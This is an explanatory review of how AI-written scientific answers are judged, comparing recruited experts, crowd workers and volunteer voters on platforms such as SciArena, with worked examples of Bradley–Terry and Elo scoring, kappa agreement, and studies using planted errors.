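# Experts or crowds as judges of AI-written scientific answers: recruitment, training, cost and reliability

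## How scientific answers are compared and ranked

AI models now answer scientists' research questions with several paragraphs of prose that cite papers. People who build or use these systems want to know which model does this best. Nobody has a list of correct answers to mark against, so evaluators often show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. That judgment is a pairwise vote, and a collection of such votes is preference data. The results depend very much on who votes. Specialists are scarce and expensive, while members of the public are easy to find but most know little about any given research topic.

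### What a judge has to check

One user of SciArena, a website where researchers compared AI answers about the scientific literature, asked, "What statistical models effectively capture polysemy development and lexical network growth?" Polysemy is when a word has more than one meaning. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) print parts of two answers in *SciArena*, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Both passages cite the same 2016 paper. According to Claude, the average polysemy of the words children use rises quickly until about 31 months of age, then more slowly. The o3 passage puts the change near 32 months and adds that the researchers measured polysemy as the average number of listed senses per word spoken.

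A judge would first want to know whether the cited paper exists, which takes a minute to check with a search engine. *The Polysemy of the Words that Children Learn over Time* (Casas, Català and colleagues, 2016) does exist, and it analyzed transcripts of conversations between children and adults.

Checking whether the paper supports the claims takes longer. Both answers are close enough to the paper's figures for when the change occurs. The abstract gives the 31st month, which seems to favor Claude, but the results section gives two figures. The change came at 31.6 months when Casas and colleagues counted senses in WordNet, a lexical database, and at 31.4 when they counted only the senses that occur in SemCor, a collection of annotated texts. o3's conclusion that the curve describes how children acquire polysemy is weaker, because the researchers counted the senses that a reference work lists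 for each word a child said. A toddler who says "book" gets credit for all 11 senses that WordNet lists for the noun, whether or not the child knows more than one of them. In their commentary on the two passages, Zhao and colleagues praise o3 for framing the curve as a description of how children acquire polysemy.

Judges also need to notice what an answer leaves out. When Casas and colleagues looked at one part of speech at a time, most of the trend disappeared. Across all words, 51.8% of children showed a significant rise, but only 8.9% did for nouns alone. This is partly because children start with nouns, which have fewer senses, and add verbs later. Neither printed passage mentions this. A judge also has to think of other papers that belong in the answer, and will notice that one is missing only if they already know it or the rival answer cites it.

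Last, the judge has to decide whether the synthesis is sound, meaning whether the pieces together answer the question. The user asked for statistical models, and a bend in an averaged curve is only loosely a statistical model. Zhao and colleagues collected another example of this failure, an answer on plants for wastewater treatment. It lists species and removal rates but doesn't explain which plant suits which kind of wastewater, so the reader would not know what to plant even if every figure were correct.

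### Why people vote instead of marking

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish. Literature reviews are a clear example. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *LitReview Arena*, a separate project from SciArena, that the structure of a good review is itself an argument about how the parts of a field relate. Two competent reviewers could organize the same papers differently. A program can measure how much a review's reference list overlaps with that of a published survey, but this doesn't show whether the review's argument holds.

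People use rating scales differently, so an answer that one person gives seven out of ten may get nine from another. Chiang and colleagues therefore asked only for comparisons. On their website Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question, reads replies from two unnamed AI models and either picks the better one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". In this field, any platform that collects votes this way and uses them to rank models is called an arena.

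A single click is simple, but it merges all the checks in the polysemy example into one vote. In LitReview Arena, each judge compares the same pair of drafts in five separate votes, on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for future research, and overall usefulness as a starting point. Separate votes can show that a draft won on coverage but lost on structure.

Developers use preference data to rank models and to train them, the two uses singled out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026). Training on votes happens in post-training, the late stage of development in which a company adjusts an already trained model toward the answers people prefer. Outside science, for example, Arena used 5 million of its visitors' votes in its 2026 work on image generators. Votes can also test model judges, which are AI models that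 compare answers in place of people. SciArena's builders set aside 2,000 votes for that purpose. The voters' habits carry over into all of these uses. If voters favor long answers for their length, a model trained on their votes will tend to write long answers.

### SciArena from question to leaderboard

Researchers from Yale University, New York University and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed SciArena, as The Decoder reported at its launch in *SciArena lets scientists compare LLMs on real research questions*. Zhao and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They wanted an alternative to expert-written benchmarks, which tend to be small and go out of date quickly, and to existing arenas, whose voters come from the general public.

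SciArena first checked each question automatically for harmful content. An AI model then turned the question into search queries for Semantic Scholar, Ai2's database of research papers, with more than 100 million abstracts and the full text of 11.7 million papers. The search returned up to 40 passages from full texts and 20 abstracts, and a ranking program kept the best 30. SciArena picked two AI models at random, gave both the question and the same 30 passages, and told them to cite nothing else. Another AI model then removed bold type and similar formatting from the answers and put all citations into one style, so that appearance would influence voters less.

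Both models worked from the same passages, so a vote compared how well they read, selected and wrote, but not how well they searched. If the search missed a landmark paper, both answers would lack it and the vote would not reflect the omission. The comparison did not include "deep research" products, which run their own searches.

The user saw the two answers side by side, without model names, and chose the first, the second, a tie or "both bad". Users could give reasons in a comment box, and the names appeared after the vote. Zhao and colleagues had gathered 20,832 votes by January 2026, of which 89% picked a winner, 8% were ties and 3% rejected both answers. OpenAI's o3 led the resulting leaderboard, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. All three date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

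Ai2 retired the live demo on July 15, 2026, but the paper, code and votes remain public. The original announcement, Ai2's *SciArena* (2025), now begins with a notice of the closure, which gives a total of 3,919 votes from 1,693 users. This total is lower than 20,832 probably because the notice seems to leave out votes from researchers whom the project recruited before it opened to the public. Users also left 985 written explanations. Citation quality came up in 23.4% of them, more than any other reason, and factual accuracy in 5.0%. Accuracy may have come up so seldom because errors were rare, or because voters seldom looked for them.

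### From votes to scores

SciArena hosted 47 AI models, which makes 1,081 possible pairs, and many of those pairs met only a few times or never. To get one ranking out of such patchy data, arenas use a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each AI model *i* a strength β, and the chance that *i* wins a vote against *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

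$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Two models with equal strengths each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. Adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change any win probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores, and the top model on a leaderboard may still write poor answers.

Suppose three AI models, A, B and C, meet in 60 votes per pair. A beats B by 40 to 20, odds of 2 to 1. B beats C by 45 to 15, odds of 3 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C at 6 to 1, or about 51 votes out of 60. Real votes are rarely so tidy. Say A wins only 42. No set of strengths now reproduces all three results, and the calculation settles on those that make the whole record of votes most probable:

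| Pair | Votes won, of 60 | Observed share | Share under fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40 | 67% | 60% |
| B against C | 45 | 75% | 68% |
| A against C | 42 | 70% | 77% |

The fitted strengths are 1.18 for A, 0.77 for B and 0 for C. Leaderboards usually convert such numbers to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, by multiplying by about 174 and adding 1,000. That gives 1,206, 1,134 and 1,000. Arena calls its own rescaling "purely cosmetic". On the Elo scale the formula becomes

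$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

where *R* is the score, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. SciArena's leaderboard has o3 at 1,151, GPT-5 at 1,123 and Llama 4 Scout, in last place, at 830. By this formula o3 would win 54% of votes against GPT-5 and 86% against Llama 4 Scout. First place over third is therefore a slim advantage in any single comparison.

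Chatbot Arena began with the chess rating procedure, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits people, whose skill changes over time, but LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group behind the site, explains that most AI models stay fixed and that the full history of votes is available. The group therefore switched to Bradley–Terry, under which the order of the votes doesn't matter, and counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

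Scores based on a limited number of votes are estimates. SciArena recalculated its scores on 100 random resamples of the votes and used the spread of the results as a margin of error. Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow.

A deeper limitation is that each AI model gets a single strength score, which assumes that one ranking holds for all voters and all questions. That assumption can be rough. On SciArena, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 1,161 in natural science and 996 in the humanities and social sciences, although some of that gap may be noise because there were only 200 votes in total. If experts and laypeople want different things, a pooled score also depends on the mix of people who voted. Analysts can add surface features, such as length or number of citations, to the calculation. They then get a style coefficient for each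 feature, which shows how strongly it sways votes.

### Agreement and kappa

One way to check whether votes are reliable is to collect two votes on each pair of answers. The share of pairs on which the two votes match is the raw agreement. Researchers call it inter-annotator agreement when the votes come from two people, and self-consistency when one person votes twice, some time apart.

Raw agreement flatters the judges, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

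$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each option. If two judges agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If each instead picks the left-hand answer 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa is only 0.38 even though the judges still agree on 80 pairs.

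Hou and colleagues had four AI models judge answers twice, the second time with an added instruction to reason step by step. Every model gave the same verdict both times in at least 84% of cases, with a kappa of at least 0.67. That is about what the kappa formula gives for 84% agreement when there are two equally common options. Agreement by chance is less likely when there are more options. Two people voting at random in SciArena's overall proportions, including ties and "both bad", would agree about 40% of the time. SciArena's figures use a weighted kappa, which can treat "A" against "tie" as a milder disagreement than "A" against "B".

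High agreement is no proof of good judgment. Two judges who both fall for the longer answer will agree with each other very well.

### Three kinds of judge

Paid crowd workers do short tasks through online platforms and are not selected for knowledge of the subject. AI companies rely on paid workers for preference data. Anthropic, for example, engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks, according to the section on crowd workers in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that records company policies.

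Volunteer voters come to a public arena on their own, usually to use AI models for free, and vote on answers to their own questions. Arena's *FAQ* says everyone is welcome because evaluation should reflect lived experience, "not just expert opinion". Volunteers are numerous, but most of them vote only a few times. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. Unlike hired judges, volunteers have the advantage of knowing what they wanted from the answer.

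Recruited experts are people a project seeks out for their knowledge of a field. SciArena signed up 102 published researchers, most of them doctoral students, and by mid-2025 they had cast more than 13,000 votes, about 130 each. For LitReview Arena, Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and gave them only topics they knew.

A single platform can mix experts and crowds. SciArena started with recruited researchers and then opened to anyone. It counted a public vote once the user had accepted the terms and passed a statistical check for abnormal voting, neither of which tests whether the voter knows the subject.

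## What non-experts miss when they compare answers

Once SciArena opened to the public, people with no background in linguistics could vote on answers about polysemy. These voters can see which answer is longer, reads more smoothly, sounds more confident or cites more papers. To find out which answer is right, they would have to open the cited papers and understand them. Few people will do that for a single vote, so most choose by the features they can easily see.

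Appearance is a much poorer guide to the correctness of AI-written answers than of human-written ones. A person who writes fluently about a subject and cites its literature has usually studied it, whereas an AI model can write fluent prose with plenty of citations whether or not the content is correct.

When two answers contradict each other, a voter can see exactly what to look up, and anyone can use a search engine. The argument above assumes that people don't check, so experiments are needed to measure how much non-experts catch.

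### Length and citations

Votes on Arena roughly fit the argument. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes from a branch of the site where AI models search the web and cite what they find. Longer answers won more often (style coefficient 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209). These coefficients mean that, between two otherwise equal models, an answer one standardized unit longer wins about 58% of votes, and one with a standardized unit more citations wins about 55%.

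The researchers then took about 800 conversations and had an AI model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with voters preferring an answer almost as strongly as supporting ones were, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. This could be because voters counted citations without opening them. But answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits, and Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. They also found that the length coefficient fell to 0.156 when users wanted a simple fact. Perhaps people rely less on length when an answer is easy to check, or perhaps they want less detail in reply to a short question.

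*OmniScientist* (2025) describes a platform for scientific questions where citations also swayed votes. In one literature-review comparison, the number of citations was almost decisive, and answers that discussed a few well-chosen papers often lost to answers that cited many.

### Planted errors in everyday answers

Votes on a live site can't show whether people noticed an error, because nobody knows where all the errors are. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) therefore used answers with deliberate errors. They took 40 questions from a set written for testing chatbots, leaving out any that required special skills, such as mathematics or coding. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered each question in six versions: correct, with one minor factual error, with several minor factual errors, with several major factual errors, with spelling mistakes, and with grammatical mistakes. It wrote each version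 at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the requested mistakes.

Pairing all 12 answers to each question, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. The crowd was 377 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a vote. Wu and Aji's other group, whom they call experts, were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, chosen for their education and command of English rather than knowledge of any subject. They judged only 200 of the comparisons, ten each, and spent about two minutes on each comparison.

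These are the Elo scores for the long answers and for the short correct one:

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Master's graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1,029 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 1,138 |
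| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 |

By the Elo formula, the correct answer would beat the one with several major errors in 83% of the graduates' votes but only 59% of the crowd's. The short correct answer would lose to the long one with major errors in 58% of the crowd's votes but beat it in 69% of the graduates'.

The crowd seems to have glanced at the answers rather than clicked at random. Random votes would pull all scores toward 1,000 and shrink every gap by about the same proportion. The crowd's scores do sit closer together than the graduates', but some gaps shrank much more than others. On average, halving an answer's length lowered its score by about 90 points with the crowd and 150 with the graduates, so the crowd's gap was around 60% as large. Its penalty for several major errors in a long answer was only a quarter as large, 66 points against 270. These ratios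 are rough, because each of the graduates' scores is based on only about 33 comparisons.

Most of the workers probably missed the errors, rather than noticing them and not minding. When Wu and Aji had people vote separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language, the crowd's accuracy scores were nearly the same for short correct answers (963) and short answers with several major errors (955). The graduates also made mistakes, but they were much better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

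Agreement between the crowd and the graduates was very low (kappa 0.08), but this alone doesn't show that the crowd judged poorly. The graduates agreed hardly any better with the two AI models that also judged the answers (0.09 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with Anthropic's Claude), even though GPT-4, like the graduates, penalized major errors heavily. The graduates also often chose ties, which count as disagreement when the other judge picks a winner. Only one graduate judged each comparison, so agreement between graduates could not be measured.

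A larger problem is that an attentive reader could have spotted these errors without any expertise. When the question was how best to deal with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary paid workers let errors through, but it provides little evidence about whether judges need to know the subject. The workers would presumably have done no better on a question about protein folding, and the graduates might have done a lot worse.

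### Checking claims against a source

Non-experts might do better with the source text in front of them. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tried this in *LONGEVAL* while hiring judges for a study of AI-written summaries. Candidates saw a summary of a science-fiction story with one clause highlighted and had to decide whether the story supported it. The researchers had planted errors in half of the clauses by negating the clause or swapping one name for another.

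Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right, and their agreement with each other (kappa) was 0.71. Amazon workers with the site's "Masters" qualification, which is a reward for past performance there and not a degree, got 62% right, with a kappa of 0.15. Guessing would get 50% right. If people guess whenever they don't know, the freelancers knew the answer for four-fifths of the clauses and the workers for about a quarter.

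Working out who knocked down whom in a story takes patience but, again, no science degree. The stories average about 5,000 words, and workers paid by the task earn less per hour if they read carefully. If carelessness is the main problem, screening, training and better pay should help, and some trained crowds do judge well.

Missing knowledge is harder to fix. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, object to both usual ways of using crowd workers. Without sources, workers can't judge whether an answer is correct. With sources, they still have to understand each document and judge whether it is valid and relevant to the answer, which can take as much knowledge as judging the answer directly. In the polysemy example, a careful layperson could find the right month in the paper's abstract but would probably not question what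 the count of word senses really measured.

Xu and colleagues hired people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields and some work experience in it. These experts compared answers in their own field and explained each choice. The researchers then examined 50 of these explanations and 50 that crowd workers had written in an earlier study of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions from web pages. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was decisive 12 times for experts and 6 times for the crowd, who more often chose an answer because it was concise or specific. Both groups cared most about whether an answer was easy to follow.

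The two groups had judged different questions, with answers from different AI models. The experts also wrote about three times as much, so they had more room to mention each quality. The numbers therefore show at most a difference in emphasis. The examples are more informative. In one, an answer about whether the body absorbs blood clots mentioned blood thinners, and an expert objected that these drugs don't break clots down. Someone without medical knowledge would be unlikely to notice that problem.

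In another example, the expert's reasoning was weaker. The question was why people go bald on top but keep the hair on the sides. The expert preferred an answer that gave both a hormonal cause and an environmental one, that the sides get less sun. But surgeons routinely move hair from the back of the head to the top, where it usually keeps growing in full sun. The sunlight explanation is therefore probably wrong, though it made the answer look more complete.

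### Lay and physician ratings of medical answers

Medicine is a closer parallel to scientific questions, because the AI models made the errors themselves and most readers can't detect them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked on a telemedicine site and had a language model answer them. Four physicians marked each answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. Across three experiments, 300 members of the public then read some of these answers along with doctors' replies.

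The public rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies, and often said they would follow the advice. Clarity may explain this, since people found the AI answers easier to understand, whether or not they were accurate. Length doesn't explain it, because the AI answers were no longer than the doctors'. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained, in clipped sentences, that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI answered in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed".

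Three verdicts of "maybe" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so some of those answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The readers did notice quality to some extent, since they rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' replies and the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors' replies.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, compared the two kinds of judge on the same answers from newer models. Three AI models answered 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople, none of whom knew which model had written what, rated every answer from 1 to 5. The averages were:

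| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: how easy to act on | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: how easy to understand | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness among the three models, while the laypeople trusted all three about equally. But the laypeople weren't asked about accuracy or completeness, so the two groups were answering different questions. When the laypeople rated how easy the advice was to act on, they saw clear differences and ranked the models in the same order as the physicians. Their ratings for ease of understanding put the models in the opposite order. The result of a lay vote could therefore depend a good deal on what the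 voters think "better" means.

Among Gemini's answers, laypeople put more trust in those that physicians rated more accurate (correlation 0.47), but ChatGPT's answers showed almost no such relationship (0.03). Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's more accurate and more complete answers harder to understand. With only 30 questions and 15 raters, these correlations could easily change in a larger study.

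### What each group looks for

Experts and laypeople judge answers differently partly because they look for different things, even before they read any answers. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant read a request to an AI model and wrote down what a good answer should contain. They then saw three AI answers and could revise their lists.

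For a question about breakfast cereal and blood sugar, one dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the recommended daily amounts of fiber and protein. A lay user asked for foods high in fiber. On Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, all the dietitians listed things to avoid, such as high-fiber foods, lactose and processed foods. The lay users wanted foods that wouldn't cause a flare-up, which is the right goal but only helps a person judge an answer if they already know which foods cause flare-ups.

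Lay users also asked for things that the experts had neglected, such as headings, bullet points, diagrams and a summary in plain words. People who had used a tutor wanted the answer to point out the student's mistakes, which the teachers did not make a priority. The teachers cared more about the reasoning behind a method. One wrote that an answer about two moving objects "should explain WHY the speeds are added together". The study was small and recorded what people said they wanted, which may differ from how they would vote.

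Experts also seem less impressed by confidence. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers tested AI systems that answer questions about papers, for example by checking whether a system drew on the right section or could read a figure. Most preferred a system that admitted its limits to one that attempted an unreliable answer.

### Errors that experts miss too

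The most direct way to test the case against crowds would be to plant errors in cited scientific answers and show them to both crowd workers and specialists. Recent experiments with planted errors have mostly tested AI reviewers on whole papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for example, used errors in mathematics, numbers and citations that ranged from subtle to blatant. These experiments still show how hard a scientific error can be to spot. For *FLAWS* (2025), two AI models each inserted one error into each of 59 papers. Human checkers judged at least 90% of each model's insertions to be real scientific errors, but found no surface inconsistencies in the text that would reveal them. A layperson could therefore read such a paper carefully and still miss the error.

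Many specialists might also miss a wrong result when the text is coherent. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave 171 neuroscientists two versions of a recent abstract, the original and one with the result changed but the text still coherent. The neuroscientists picked the original 63.4% of the time. Among the fifth of responses with the highest self-rated expertise on the item, the figure was 66.2%. AI models averaged 81.4%.

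The Amazon workers did about as well on the story summaries, although the tasks have little in common. The neuroscientists had to predict which result was real without seeing the paper. A judge who votes on an AI answer from memory is in a similar position, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that expertise helps such a judge less than one might hope. The neuroscientists were right more often when they felt confident, so they had some sense of their own limits.

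Experts miss errors even when they have the whole paper in front of them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 60 published papers from AI research. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers examined each one and confirmed 263, more than four per paper, though they considered only 86 substantive. The papers' authors and reviewers had presumably overlooked most of these. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), an expert evaluator found four errors in how papers on microbes and cancer presented their results. OpenAI's GPT-5 found only one of those four, plus three that the expert had missed.

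The researchers who confirmed those 263 mistakes knew where to look. Experts seem to be much better at recognizing an error that someone points out than at finding it on their own. A judge comparing two answers usually gets no hint of where an error is unless the answers disagree.

Missing information is probably the hardest thing to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all made by deleting something from a paper.

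## Recruiting, vetting and training expert judges

Specialists are better able than laypeople to notice what an answer leaves out, but general knowledge of a field may not be enough. Projects that recruit experts differ a lot in how much knowledge they ask for and how carefully they check it.

### Who counts as an expert

For SciArena, Zhao and colleagues recruited researchers with at least two peer-reviewed papers and some experience using AI tools for literature research. An appendix lists all 102 by position, field and number of publications. All are students, with 67 listed as PhD students and 35 as graduate students. Just over a third have two to five publications, and only seven have more than ten. Their votes are better described as the preferences of published graduate students than as those of experts.

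Other projects have lower requirements. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) built HaluQuestQA, a collection of judgments on long answers in seven fields. They hired judges through Prolific, a website where researchers find study participants, and accepted native English speakers aged 22 to 32 from the US and UK with an undergraduate or graduate degree in the field. The age limit excluded nearly all senior specialists. But the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and a bachelor's degree in law may be enough to judge an explanation of, for instance, the difference between copyright and trademark.

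Some studies draw their experts from a very broad field. *M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific claims, used 92 "domain experts" hired through Prolific. Those who judged general science needed a graduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a civil engineer could count as an expert on a claim about chemistry.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) recruited a relatively senior group of 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The group included 23 faculty members, seven research scientists at companies, national laboratories or institutes, six postdocs and nine PhD students.

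More senior judges are not necessarily better at this work. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports, and accepted only current PhD students. In their trial rounds, more senior researchers had strong, broad expertise but were often less attuned to fine details. Huang and colleagues don't say how many senior researchers they tried, so this is closer to an impression than a finding. It is plausible, though, because a PhD student may have read the cited paper last month, while a professor may not have used the method in years. Professors may be better at other tasks, such as judging whether a review identifies the research gaps that matter. No professors took part in SciArena's early voting, so those votes can't show whether professors would have voted differently.

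### Finding judges and keeping them

Cold email is slow but reaches people who don't work on online platforms. Kim and colleagues first emailed scientists a description of the project and the time it would take. Those who were interested received a list of ten papers, picked any they felt qualified to assess, and had at least a month to do the work. Recruitment took from September 2025 to April 2026. *MedFabric* (2026), which concerns made-up claims in medical text, also recruited by cold email and used three judges.

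Other projects recruit through institutions or platforms. Huang and colleagues used university channels. Prolific lets researchers filter a large pool of people who have already signed up for paid tasks. This is convenient, but it selects for people who do many such tasks. The judges for *M2-Verify* had completed an average of about 2,500 approved submissions.

An open invitation costs the organizers less effort per person. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) describes an arena where clinicians, and only clinicians, compare AI answers to their own medical questions. SciArena's public site had no such restriction. The two approaches yield very different amounts of work per person:

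| Group of judges | People | Judgments | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena, recruited, first four months | 102 | over 13,000 | about 127 |
| HaluQuestQA, recruited | 21 | 698 questions | 35 to 50 |
| LitReview Arena, recruited | 105 | about 3,000 | about 29 |
| MedArena, volunteers, first seven weeks or so | over 300 | over 1,200 | about 4 |
| SciArena, users up to July 2026 | 1,693 | 3,919 | 2.3 |

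A judgment took more work in some studies than in others. In LitReview Arena, one judgment includes five votes on a pair of literature reviews, and judges for HaluQuestQA also marked and explained errors. Within SciArena, where everyone did the same task, the average recruit cast about 55 times as many votes as the average user in the later count. At the users' rate, collecting 13,000 votes would have taken roughly 5,600 people. Ai2 doesn't explain how its two counts relate, so they should not be added together.

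Volunteers bring a variety of expertise. MedArena's first 300 or so clinicians came from more than 80 subspecialties. In a small panel, each person's habits strongly influence the results. SciArena's 102 recruits included 15 computer scientists but only two linguists, two physicists and two historians. If the two linguists voted at the average rate, they cast about 250 votes in total. If both preferred long answers, that would have had a large effect on which models seemed best at linguistics.

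Volunteers also choose when to stop, so the most active ones could be unusually satisfied with the tool. Someone who finds the answers useless will probably leave after a vote or two, while someone who likes the tool may return for months. Recruits have agreed to a certain amount of work and are more likely to finish it whatever they think of the answers.

### Checking credentials

MedArena's voters have the clearest credential to check, because medicine is a licensed profession. Clinicians sign in through Doximity, a professional network for medical workers, or enter their National Provider Identifier, a number that identifies US health-care providers. A Doximity login ties the voter to an existing professional account, but the number is weaker evidence because anyone can look up a doctor's in a public directory.

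Research has no equivalent license, so organizers look for publications or degrees. For LitReview Arena, Zhao and colleagues (the lead author is not SciArena's Zhao) used an online questionnaire. It asked for a name and phone number, research areas, the person's own publications and at least five papers they knew well, identified by DOI, the permanent code that journals assign to each article. This design is sensible because organizers can check whether the name matches the publications, and the list of familiar papers shows what the person reads.

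The questionnaire took a typical respondent eight and a half minutes, but the fastest finished in 31 seconds. That is hardly enough time to go through eight lists of subfields and find five DOIs, unless the person had the DOIs ready or left questions blank. Zhao and colleagues screened the 107 responses before assigning work and report 105 judges, so the screening seems to have excluded very few people. Its main effect was probably to sort judges by topic.

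Recruitment platforms can do part of the vetting. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in AI-written medical text, used general practitioners hired from Prolific's pool of "Domain Experts". Prolific says it reviews professional certifications when verifying this group. This is a stronger check than an ordinary Prolific filter, which generally relies on what participants say about themselves, but researchers still depend on a process they don't run.

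*MedFabric* collected identifying information only to confirm that each judge had a biomedical background, then deleted it immediately. This protects the judges' privacy, but nobody can later verify who they were. SciArena's anonymous table is a reasonable compromise, since readers can at least see each recruit's career stage, field and publication range.

Even a genuine credential shows only that a person once earned a degree or published a paper, not that the same person is doing the judging, is paying attention, and knows the topic.

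### Matching judges to topics

The simplest way to match judges to topics is to let the judges ask the questions. Users of SciArena and MedArena did this, so they usually voted on subjects they cared about. But people tend to ask about things they don't know. A cardiologist who asks about a rare skin disease may be little better than a layperson at spotting a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by having judges write questions they could already answer, or at least check. Each judge wrote six, all within an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Judges could not ask for predictions or opinions. AI systems wrote reports in response, and each judge chose the three they felt most confident about checking. The final collection contains 15 reports, which suggests that there were only five judges. This method matches reports to judges' expertise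 about as closely as possible, but it leaves out the reports that judges found hardest to assess.

Kim and colleagues also let judges choose, but from existing papers. They kept a paper only if one of their scientists worked in its subfield. In LitReview Arena, the organizers instead took topics from highly cited survey papers, labeled each by field and subfield, and assigned it to people who had reported knowing that area.

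Huang and colleagues' trial rounds suggest that an expert's specialism has to match the topic of a report very closely. In one example, a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models, which means training a model through rewards, had to check a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Both topics belong to research on language models, but work outside the specialist's own topic was often slower and contained more errors. The same was true when specialists in retrieval-augmented generation checked reports on reinforcement learning. People's knowledge of a topic also went out of date after they moved to a new one. The trial observations don't include error rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

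If they are right, LitReview Arena's matching may be too loose. Its questionnaire divides AI research into eight areas and 50 subfields, and "Large Language Models" is a single subfield. On average, respondents ticked at least one subfield in about five of the eight areas. Some researchers work across several areas, but few can keep up with the literature in all of them. Asking people to rank their three best subfields, or to name a paper they would expect to see in a review on the assigned topic, would make the matching more selective.

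Close matching also makes second opinions hard to get. Zhao and colleagues sought second votes on some of SciArena's comparisons from people with closely aligned research backgrounds, but linguistics had only one other recruit. Huang and colleagues report that second judges from slightly different specialties often deferred to the first judge or settled on the same superficial verdict. This increased agreement between the two judges without improving their accuracy.

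### Training and instructions

Training means different things in different studies. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examines how papers on language technology describe their human judges. It counts practice rounds, trial tasks and calibration sessions as training, but also previous hands-on experience with the software. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that judges were trained unless the paper describes the training.

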